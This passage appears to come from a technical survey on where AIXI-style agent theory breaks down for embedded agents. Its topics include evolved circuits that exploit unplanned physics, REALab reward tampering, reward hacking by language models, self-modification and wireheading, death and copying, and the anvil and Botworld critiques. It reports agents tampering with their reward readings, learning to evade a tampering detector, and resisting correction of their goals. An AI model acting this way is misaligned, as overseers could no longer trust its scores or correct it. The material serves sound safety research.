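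The slower model did not help Jev during the games, so its reasoning caused no delay. But it had worked out its advice by replaying saved moments of the games and trying other moves in a paused or slowed version. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such practice may be impossible in physical settings or where actions cannot be undone.

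## What happens when physical effects bypass the interface?

Besides taking time, a computation draws current, heats its chip and gives off weak radio waves. The closed channel assumption leaves out such effects because they are neither actions nor percepts. But in two experiments with real electronics, automated searches produced circuits that depended on physical effects the experimenters had not planned for.

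### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by changing the bits in its memory. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had one input and one output, and occupied a 10 × 10 corner of cells on the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours.

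The task would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed from one tone to the other. It then copied the best string into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores.

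| Generation | Behaviour of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly copies the input to the output |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Correct (with high and low reversed) except for rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct except for infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks. The chip's makers intended each cell to work as a logic gate, with an output that is either high or low. But the cells are made of transistors, which can also produce intermediate voltages, and the evolving circuits used these voltages.

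To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and found that only about half of it could affect the output. A program then fixed cells at a constant value one at a time and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells unfixed. Some had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them did severe damage, even though the value it computed was not sent to any other part of the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

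Temperature also affected the circuit. The chip's case was at 31 °C during evolution, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone. When open windows on a cool evening brought the chip down to 23.5 °C, the output sometimes jumped briefly to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone.

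Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

In Thompson's measurements, the circuit worked across a 10-degree range and failed gradually outside it. A well-known retelling in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) overstates the dependence on temperature, saying the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Still, the same 1,800 bits behaved differently in different places. In the two-box picture, a policy stays the same whatever environment a modeller pairs it with. Here the bits alone did not determine the policy, so anyone comparing two such circuits would also have to specify the piece of silicon and its temperature.

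### An accidental radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. The search could connect ten transistors in any way through a board of programmable switches, but it had no capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's frequency.

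Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any output signal, even noise, and added a larger reward for a steady signal at the right frequency:

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big)$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction is the lowest sampled frequency divided by the highest, so a signal that averages 25 kHz but varies between 20 and 30 kHz gets two-thirds of the full reward for frequency. The designers counted only $a$ at 60 Hz or below, so that circuits could not earn the frequency reward by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

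Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance so high that even a very weak signal could affect the circuit.

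A test supported this explanation. When someone brought a hand close to the circuit, its output voltage rose and stayed high, and it fell if the person was earthed. This confirmed that the circuit had the high resistance such a receiver needs, but it did not identify the computers as the source. Bird and Layzell say only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

Other circuits depended on other equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave current a path to 0 volts. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again, with the iron on or off, only after the computer reset the switches in the original order.

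### Selection without a model

Both searches built circuits, measured them and kept the ones that scored well. Suppose a designer expects design $x$ to score $f(x)$, but overlooked effects add $b(x)$. The search ranks designs by the measured total, $f(x) + b(x)$. If one circuit scores 0.3 by partly oscillating, and another scores 0.1 by partly oscillating plus 0.5 from a radio signal, the search keeps the second.

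Nothing in this process has to represent radio waves, because the search handles only strings and scores, and the circuit responds to voltages. Even the researchers may not be able to explain how a circuit works. Six years after Thompson's paper, Bird and Layzell could say only that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle analogue property, possibly stray capacitance.

Selection can exploit a physical effect only if the effect occurs during testing and small changes to a design can make it raise the score. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, failed. Evolved designs can also come to rely on anything that stays constant during testing. Thompson therefore proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked under all conditions would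 score well. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) offers an open platform for repeating such experiments.

Once someone discovers an effect like this, a modeller can redraw the boundary and add temperature or radio signals to the circuit's percepts. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer must decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect the circuit. An agent model that assumes a fixed interface has the same limit.

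Simulations can still contain unintended channels. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers trained agents to win small battles in the game *StarCraft II*. The agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over the units and fought well enough to earn the reward. Training had reinforced leaving the area because it led to reward, much as selection had favoured the radio.

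### Planning to use a channel

An agent that plans could use a channel it has never tried, but only if it has a hypothesis in which the channel exists and predicts that using the channel will increase its reward. Whether AIXI could form such hypotheses is a separate dispute. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, without experimental evidence, that a capable AI with no chance to tamper with its rewards during training might later work out that a computer in its environment stores them, and act very differently once it could reach that computer.

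Kenton and colleagues' causal test helps separate the two cases by checking whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If someone switched off the computers, the finished radio circuit would stay the same, and only a new search could produce a different one. But a planner could change its plan as soon as it learned the computers were off.

The difference also affects what designers can learn from testing. A trick found by selection has to raise scores during the search, so designers can find it by examining high-scoring candidates or discourage it by varying the test conditions. A planner, however, might behave as intended in every test and then use the channel at its first real opportunity.

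### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is an early test bed for agents that can affect their own feedback. The agent collects apples in a simulated three-dimensional world. It has no separate reward channel and learns its reward from the distance between two blocks, which it can push or carry like any other object.

Suppose the true reward is 1. The system places the second block 1 unit to the right of the first block's original position, so the agent reads a reward of 1. If the agent has pushed the first block 5 units to the left, the agent reads 6, and all later readings are also 5 too high. Moving the second block changes only the next reading, because the system repositions that block at each step.

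In the main task of *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), small apples were worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The paper counted an episode as tampering if a reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, sent directly | 6% | 14.8 |
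| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ratings of its own actions | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ratings of separately drawn actions | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the first row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% shows how often it moved them by accident. The ordinary learner in the second row went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent, but an agent trained against the detector learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

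In the last two rows, a simulated supervisor rated actions by their long-term consequences, and the agent maximised only the next rating. Agents rated on the actions they performed tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples but did not seek one out. In the last row, the agent drew two actions independently from its policy, performed one and asked for a rating of the other.

Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 2 and pushing a block deserves 0, but pushing adds 10 to the next reading. An agent rated on its own actions gets 10 for pushing and 2 for collecting. If the agent instead asks for a rating of a separately drawn action, and pushes half the time, pushing adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Collecting then averages 7 and pushing averages 5, so the better action gets the higher rating. This works only if tampering shifts all ratings equally and the supervisor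 can judge long-term consequences. Here the ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards, which a real supervisor would not have.

The agents in these experiments learned to tamper by trial and error. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to learn that moving the blocks increased their reward, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance. They also say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working.

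REALab still fits the two-box picture, since the agent affects the blocks through its ordinary actions and its program lies outside the simulated world. An optimal policy for the readings therefore still exists, but it doesn't achieve what the designer wants because the readings no longer match the true reward.

### Later tests with language models

Researchers have since given language models similar opportunities. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in older, simpler grid worlds and found that, even without training on the tasks, they got high visible rewards but did worse on hidden safety objectives. Training them on the visible reward raised it but didn't improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered that score. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

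*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let a model alter the environment that scored its answers, so it could earn a high score with a wrong solution. The paper presents this setup as a way to study the behaviour. It notes that real coding systems are not typically set up this way and that restricting the model's permissions is usually simpler.

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes basing rewards only on evidence the agent cannot write. The agent acts through recorded paths, a separate program it cannot reach signs each action as it happens, and the agent gets a reward only if the record meets every requirement of the task. This design attempts to build the closed channel that the theory assumes, and it depends on the designers knowing every path the agent can use. Designers can miss paths even when the system is entirely software. For example, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported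 in August that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

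## What happens when the agent can be rewritten, ended or copied?

A technician can replace the can robot's policy file, scrap the robot, or load the file and its records onto a second robot, so that two machines continue from the same history. Each of these events violates the assumption that there is a single, lasting agent.

When AIXI plans, it assumes that its future versions will choose the actions that maximise expected utility, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent whose program can change has to work out what its future versions will do.

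### Code that the environment can read

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, split the agent into two parts. Its code is a text in the world, and an executor outside the world runs that text instantly, however much computation it needs. At each step, the code produces an action $a$ and the code $c$ for the next step. After a history $h$, the agent values this pair as

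$$v_t(h, a, c) = \sum_{o}\rho(o \mid h, a, c)\,\big[\,w\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\,\big], \qquad h' = hao$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's belief about the next observation $o$, $u$ is its utility function, and $w$ is a weight that depends on how far ahead the step is. The term $c(h')$ is what the new code would do next, so the agent judges every possible successor by its current standards.

When only the agent can see its code, it never needs to change the code, because it can work out what any other program would do and take the same action. But if the environment can also read the code, it can reward the agent for being a certain program as well as for acting in a certain way.

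Orseau and Ring explore what happens when an agent can be rewritten with an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. A trusted scientist promises eternal happiness to anyone who agrees to become as intelligent as a stone, though the operation might go wrong. In the model, the simpleton is a program that always takes action 0.

Suppose a reward-seeking agent gives probability $p$ to the offer being genuine. If it is, accepting brings a reward of 1 at every step and refusing brings the agent's usual average, $\bar{r}$. Over $m$ steps, accepting is worth at least $mp$, even if a false offer would bring nothing. Refusing is worth at most $m(1-p+p\bar{r})$. The agent therefore accepts, at the latest, when

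$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that usually averages 0.5 accepts once it is more than two-thirds sure, while one that averages 0.9 may not accept until it is about 91% sure.

Agents that want other things respond differently:

- A goal-seeking agent gains utility once, when it reaches its goal. For some goals it accepts, because everything else it has tried has failed.
- A prediction-seeking agent gains utility from correct predictions. It would accept at once if it already knew that the change would make the world easy to predict. Orseau and Ring could not settle what a learning version would do, since by the time it understood the offer it might already predict well enough.
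- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It accepts when it has little left to learn as it is and expects the change to bring complex new observations.
- A survival agent gains utility only while its code stays the same, so it refuses.

Orseau and Ring present these results as strong arguments and not as full proofs.

The model also undermines the usual test of a learning agent, which compares its choices with those of an agent that has the same history but knows the true environment. A self-modifying agent could pass by becoming a simpleton at the first step, because the informed agent would share that history, become a simpleton too, and agree with it from then on. Orseau and Ring tried comparing the learner with an informed agent that keeps its intelligence, but no reward-seeking learner can be optimal by that standard in every environment. If it always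 refuses the offer, it loses reward where the offer is genuine, and if it ever accepts, it may lose everything where the offer is a trick. They found no satisfactory replacement for the test, so this extension loses a learning guarantee as well as the privacy of the agent's state.

### Code that the environment can change

In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the code too. Each observation arrives with the program that the executor will run next. The environment may have altered or deleted this program, much as it can alter an agent's memory in Orseau and Ring's later work. The companion paper also gives the agent a "delusion box", which lets it change its observations in any way it specifies before it receives them.

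| Agent | Use of the delusion box | Attitude to its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Sets every reward to 1 | Protects it |
| Goal-seeking | Shows itself the observations that count as success | Depends on the goal, but may look for a safe place first |
| Prediction-seeking | Makes its observations easy to predict | Protects it, but can't watch for threats while using the box |
| Knowledge-seeking | Avoids relying on it | Protects it in order to keep learning |

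The reward-seeking agent can become indistinguishable from a survival agent, whose utility is defined as 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau show this for a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent's code only with a simpleton, and the agent still receives true information alongside its faked reward. The agent can always set its reward to 1 while it has its original code, and the simpleton sets it to 0, so the reward matches the survival agent's utility. The argument covers agents that already know their environment, and Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to end up behaving the same way.

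A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because it chose the box's program itself, so it learns nothing new about the outside world from the output. Orseau makes the same point in the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), where he contrasts knowledge with rewards, which an agent can fake. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classifies such shortcuts to reward, known as wireheading, for a range of agents that starts with AIXI and becomes gradually more embedded.

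Protecting its code can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose the environment deletes a survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. The agent eventually stops trying action 0, so it will never notice if that action becomes harmless.

This deletion is reversible only because the executor is outside the world and can resume as soon as the code is restored. Computation therefore still uses no resources in the world, and every possible program still has a defined value. Orseau and Ring removed the executor in their 2012 work on space-time embedded intelligence, in which the environment computes the whole agent.

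### Judging a rewrite by present or future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which agents would rewrite themselves if they could. In their model, each action combines an action on the environment with a choice of the next policy or utility function. Ordinary learning does not count as a rewrite, since it leaves the policy fixed.

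An action refers to a new policy by a name, such as the text of a program, because it could not contain the policy itself. A policy is a function of past actions, among other things, so a set of actions that contained every policy would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot select them.

Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions:

$$\begin{aligned}
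Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]
\end{aligned}$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of the remaining steps by the same criterion, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then, $u_{t+1}$, while the other two agents use their present one, $u_t$. Only the realistic agent takes into account that its next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, may differ from its present policy, $\pi$.

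Suppose the can robot has two steps left, doesn't discount the future, and gains a utility of 0.5 from each can. Its first step offers three options:

- It can collect a can and leave its program alone. It will then collect another can at the second step.
- It can grab a crate of cans worth 0.8 from behind its open circuit board. This pulls out a cable, and the damaged program will do nothing at the second step.
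- It can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It collects nothing now and, having no reason to work, nothing later.

| First step | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a can | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Grab the crate | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |
| Replace the utility function | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

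The hedonistic robot replaces its utility function, the ignorant robot grabs the crate, and the realistic robot collects a can. The realistic column also shows what the robot will actually achieve, measured by its original utility function.

The example ties each rewrite to a particular world action, but in the full model any rewrite can accompany any world action. An ignorant agent in that model has no preference among rewrites, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent does best by its own measure if it always chooses a utility function that returns 1.

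They also prove a safety result for realistic agents, which has several conditions:

- The agent's beliefs about percepts, and its utility functions, do not depend on which rewrites it has made.
- Its first policy is optimal by the realistic value function.
- It knows what each rewrite will do to its later behaviour.

Every policy that the agent later adopts will then choose actions that are optimal by the agent's original utility function. If a possible successor would act worse than the present policy after some percept, choosing it has a lower expected value, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. The agent therefore rejects that successor, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The result holds only on-policy, so a later policy may still act badly after histories that the agent's own actions would not produce.

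*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that an agent will keep its utility function if it rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction, so their agent may choose among equally good rewrites, such as one that makes the same decisions faster, but it still won't make a harmful one.

The Simpleton Gambit doesn't contradict this result, even though Orseau and Ring's agent is realistic too, because the theorem's first condition excludes environments that read the agent's code. Such an environment can return different percepts after different rewrites, so becoming a simpleton may bring more reward by the agent's original standard. The condition also excludes a trading partner who demands a binding change to the agent's code, as in the Botworld game that critics have used against AIXI. Everitt and colleagues had dropped the assumption of a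 single lasting agent, but their theorem still depends on part of the assumption that the agent's state is private.

Even when the conditions hold, "safe" means only that the agent stays faithful to its first utility function. If the designers specified that function badly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility, including Thompson sampling. The agent could still tamper with its percepts, which the theorem does not rule out. For example, a chess program that refuses to change its goal might still alter the software that reports who won.

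### Death as missing probability

AIXI's formula already allows for an ending, because its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines the chance of dying after history $h$ and action $a$ as this shortfall:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)$$

The interpretation is natural because a policy chooses an action only after a percept. If none arrives, the agent never acts again.

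Hutter's robot with a flat battery, by contrast, keeps receiving rewards of zero. The paper proves that the two descriptions are equivalent for any agent that maximises expected reward. Assigning the missing probability to a death percept that repeats forever with zero reward does not change the value of any policy, so death has a value of zero even though no designer chose that number.

As a result, the range of rewards matters. Suppose a robot can either work for two more steps at a reward of 0.6 each or drive down a staircase and destroy itself. Working is worth 1.2 and being destroyed is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, working is worth −0.8 while being destroyed is still worth 0, so the robot now prefers the stairs.

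Such a shift is harmless in an ordinary problem because every policy loses the same total, but here a policy that ends early loses less. The paper proves that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks certain death whenever it can. A designer can prevent this reversal by including the death percept explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others.

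The paper tentatively suggests using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. But such an agent could also be dangerous, and its designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

An agent that doesn't know its environment also has trouble learning how likely it is to die. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely. They produce the same percepts, but one is safe and the other kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. After ten steps of survival, the weight of the risky environment has fallen to

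$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{1+0.9^{10}} \approx 0.26$$

The agent then estimates that its risk at the next step is about 2.6%. After 50 steps, its estimate falls to about 0.05%. If the environment is the risky one, the true risk is still 10%.

The update is sound, because survival is evidence of safety. But the agent can't learn from its own death, the one event that would be decisive evidence of danger. The paper proves that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying shrinks to zero along its actual history, whatever the true risk. AIXI can still learn which percepts will follow if it survives.

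AIXI can keep believing that some actions would kill it. If jumping off a cliff is fatal and everything else is safe, AIXI never jumps, so its experience doesn't weaken its belief that jumping would be fatal. It becomes confident that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

Death breaks only the "lasting" part of the assumption that there is a single, lasting agent. Once the modeller adds the death percept, the environment is an ordinary one with well-defined alternatives, and the agent can still find the best policy by working backwards.

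### One history, two successors

Copying is harder to fit into the two-box picture. Suppose someone copies the can robot's program and full history into a second robot. At the next step, the first robot receives a reward of 1 and the second receives 0. Each robot receives a definite percept, but the history they share has no single next percept. Since both percepts are certain to occur, $\nu(e \mid ha)$ would have to give each a probability of 1, for a total of 2, which no semimeasure allows.

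*The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) models this with numbered slots, which are like robot bodies or computers. Each slot is empty or holds one program. At every step, all the programs act, the environment copies programs between slots, and it then sends an observation to each occupied slot. A program stays where it is only if the environment copies it back into its own slot, so one operation covers several events:

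| Event | Where the program in slot 1 goes |
|---|---|
| Staying put | Slot 1 |
| Teleportation | Slot 2 |
| Duplication | Slots 1 and 2 |
| Deletion | Nowhere |

The environment can copy programs but cannot read them. The programs have no direct access to their slot numbers or to what the other programs do. Each program has one line of past slots but may have many lines of future slots.

Orseau found no single obvious way to define an agent's value in this setting, and proposed several. Some depend on the agent's location and others on the set of its copies. Any value that averages over successors needs weights, which the original theory does not supply:

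$$V(ha) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(r_i + V_i\big), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the next reward in slot $i$, $V_i$ is the value of what follows that reward, and $\lambda_i$ is how much the agent counts the successor in that slot as its own future. Suppose the robot can refuse duplication and receive a reward of 0.6, or accept it and have one successor receive 1 and the other 0, with no rewards afterwards.

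| Rule for the weights | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Value of duplication | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the present slot | 1 | 0 | 1 | Accept |
| Divide equally among copies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | Refuse |

The rules also give different answers about teleportation. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) describes a device that scans and takes apart a person's body, sends the information at the speed of light, and rebuilds it far away. Whether the result is the same person is an old puzzle, and the paper uses the slots to analyse thought experiments of this kind. An agent that counts only its present slot should regard teleportation as death, while one that divides its weight among its copies should regard it as a journey, since the single successor gets all the weight.

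Even the second agent should care about the order of events. Suppose a future in slot 2 is worth 10. If the device moves the program there directly, the agent values the procedure at 10. If the device copies the program there and deletes the original a step later, the agent values the procedure at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, although the same program ends up in the same slot.

The weights also affect learning. Suppose an agent thinks two cases are equally likely. In the first, it stays single and sees a red light. In the second, it becomes two copies, one of which sees a red light and the other a blue one. The agent then sees red. If the copies share the weight equally, red had a probability of 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the probability that a copy exists falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the agent instead uses the probability that at least one successor sees red, which is 1 in both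 cases, the probability that a copy exists stays at 1/2.

Copying violates the assumption that there is a single agent, but it leaves much of the separation between agent and environment in place. In Orseau's framework, each slot has a fixed interface, all programs take turns with the environment, and a computer of unlimited power outside the world runs them. Orseau also focuses mostly on environments in which the agents do not interact, because interaction between universal agents is much harder to analyse. For any set of actions, the environment still assigns a definite probability to every combination of copies and observations, so the alternatives remain defined. To rank them, the agent also has to know how much each successor counts as its own future.

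## Is the separation a fatal flaw in AIXI?

AIXI's formula has no term for a copy of the agent, a rewritten program or a crushed computer. Critics conclude that AIXI is the wrong starting point for a theory of real agents, even as an ideal that nobody will build. Their argument runs as follows:

- No hypothesis in AIXI's class describes a world that computes AIXI.
- An agent cannot act on a fact it cannot represent.
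- Facts about how the world computes an agent often affect which action is best.
- AIXI is therefore a poor foundation for a theory of real agents.

LessWrong's *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as saying that AIXI and AIXI*tl* "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens, because they cannot represent an outside event changing their own computation. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, developed this into a dialogue between a critic and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, designed games in which an agent loses reward because it lacks such facts. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about.

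### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI values an action by adding up the weights of the programs that would produce each possible future. Some programs print the required percepts only after a very long run and others never do, and there is no general method for telling them apart. A computer can raise its estimate of each total by running more and more programs, but it can never determine how far the estimate falls below the true total.

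To choose the better of two actions, AIXI must compare two totals that are never final, which is harder than anything its environments have to do. After a year of computing, one action might be worth at least 0.3 and the other at least 0.2, but programs that are still running could later raise the second figure to 0.4. A process outside AIXI's hypothesis class therefore generates part of its history, which is why Wyeth and Hutter describe its situation as unrealizable.

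AIXI*tl* is computable but has a similar problem, because it exceeds its own limits on program length and running time.

The critics are right that AIXI cannot represent a world that computes it exactly, but it can consider worlds that contain computable approximations of it. Any machine that people could build would be such an approximation. Xia adds that a small program can contain generalisations about a larger one, as a brain can think about a galaxy. Bensinger published anonymous comments from three AIXI researchers, one of whom suggested that no agent can fully understand its own workings but had no formal version of this claim.

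Bensinger replies that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis but not every hypothesis about its own location in the world. Each of its hypotheses uses the same fixed rule, that AIXI's percepts are whatever the program prints. AIXI could therefore know everything about a computer in the room, including what an anvil would do to it, without being able to consider that this computer is doing AIXI's own thinking.

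### Imitating a side effect

An agent may not need the missing hypothesis if another one makes the same predictions. Suppose the can robot has a microphone, and long calculations make its cooling fan noisy. The next percept then depends on the history $h$, the action $a$ and a side effect $s$ of the computation. If the robot runs a fixed deterministic policy on reliable hardware, the same history always leads to the same computation, so $s$ is a function of $h$. A modeller can then define

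$$\nu(e \mid ha) = P(e \mid h, a, s(h))$$

where $P$ gives the true probabilities. This $\nu$ is an ordinary environment that simply plays fan noise after certain histories. It belongs to AIXI's class if a program can compute it, which is plausible for a robot with an ordinary chip. If an actual AIXI were doing the calculating, its side effects might be uncomputable too.

The same anonymous researcher made this argument about damage. If action 1 has the effect of action 2 from cycle 718 onwards, that is another environment, and AIXI's class includes it as long as the change is computable.

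AIXI can therefore predict the effects of its own hardware on-policy without representing that hardware as its own. But $s(h)$ has only one value for each history because the policy is fixed, so the imitation gives no information about what would happen if the agent computed differently.

Soares's HeatingUp game shows how much this can matter. A robot called Rob can cooperate with another robot, Omega, or exploit it, but working out how to exploit Omega requires a long calculation that heats Rob's processor. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1 whatever Rob does. Omega defects exactly when it detects that Rob has heated up.

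If Rob runs AIXI*tl*, the algorithm searches through a vast number of programs before every action, so Rob always heats up and always gets 1. The hypothesis that Omega always defects predicts every percept perfectly, and under that hypothesis both of Rob's actions are worth 1. A simple program that cooperated without a long calculation would get 2. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI generally does not learn the value of actions it doesn't take. Here the better alternative, thinking less, is not even among the commands Rob can send.

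A modeller could add a command that switches off the processor for the next round. Rob might then learn to use it, but the calculation needed to choose it the first time would already have produced heat.

### A trade that requires new code

Soares's other game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can read the registers, or numbered memory slots, that hold one another's programs. Rob carries cargo worth $1, and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if Rob commits in advance. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXI*tl*, so it inspects Rob's first eight registers. These must contain a short program that will clearly drop Rob's cargo on the next step. Rob's other registers can hold code that takes over again after the trade.

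A short program published with the game wins the $100 within the five steps allowed. AIXI*tl* never wins, no matter how large it is or how often it plays, because it controls only the register that holds its next command, while Omega's condition also covers the registers that hold its program.

Soares anticipated the objection that AIXI*tl* could win by standing outside Botworld and designing Rob's program. He agreed, and said this was his point, since AIXI*tl* fails only when it is run inside the world. He also answered the complaint that a game that inspects source code is unfair. Rob can read Omega's code too and can play as often as it likes, he argued, so an intelligent agent should eventually work out what Omega wants. He gave HeatingUp as an example of a similar failure in which nobody reads any code.

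In the discussion that followed, someone predicted that AIXI would copy the visible moves of a winning program, going to Omega's square and then waiting forever. A commenter replied that AIXI would drop any hypothesis that predicted success from waiting as soon as waiting failed. This is correct, but AIXI would still fail if none of its available moves worked.

Another commenter pointed out that AIXI's class of possible environments includes ones that stop responding to its outputs at some point and respond to a successor program instead. AIXI could then try to leave behind a good successor. The reply was that the successor would have to be computable, so it couldn't be AIXI, and that AIXI would have no evidence beforehand about what would follow the change. In the end, the two largely agreed that learning is difficult for any agent when a single mistake can be permanent.

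AIXI could use such a hypothesis in Botworld only if one of its actions could rewrite its registers. Soares considered connecting AIXI*tl*'s output to its own code, but said the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. The known theorems would not cover the new program, because it might not have a model of its environment.

The game refutes only the claim that AIXI*tl*, if the world itself ran it, would still do at least as well as every program within its limits on length and time. It does not show that some other general learner would do better, because the winning program was written for this game and learns nothing.

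### Will AIXI drop the anvil?

Rob can play these games repeatedly, but an agent that crushes its computer can't try again. AIXI's observations so far fit both the hypothesis that the anvil will end its rewards and the hypothesis that they will continue, so its choice depends on the relative weights of the two.

Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 in each of its 1,000 remaining steps if it leaves the anvil alone, for a total of 500. Dropping the anvil brings no further reward under one hypothesis and a total of 510 under another, because the agent discovers something useful. AIXI drops the anvil if the probability of the fatal hypothesis is below 10/510, or about 2%. If the program for the fatal hypothesis is five bits longer than the program for the other, the fatal hypothesis has a probability of 1/33, or 3%, and AIXI leaves the anvil alone. One more bit lowers that probability to 1/65,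 or 1.5%, and AIXI drops it.

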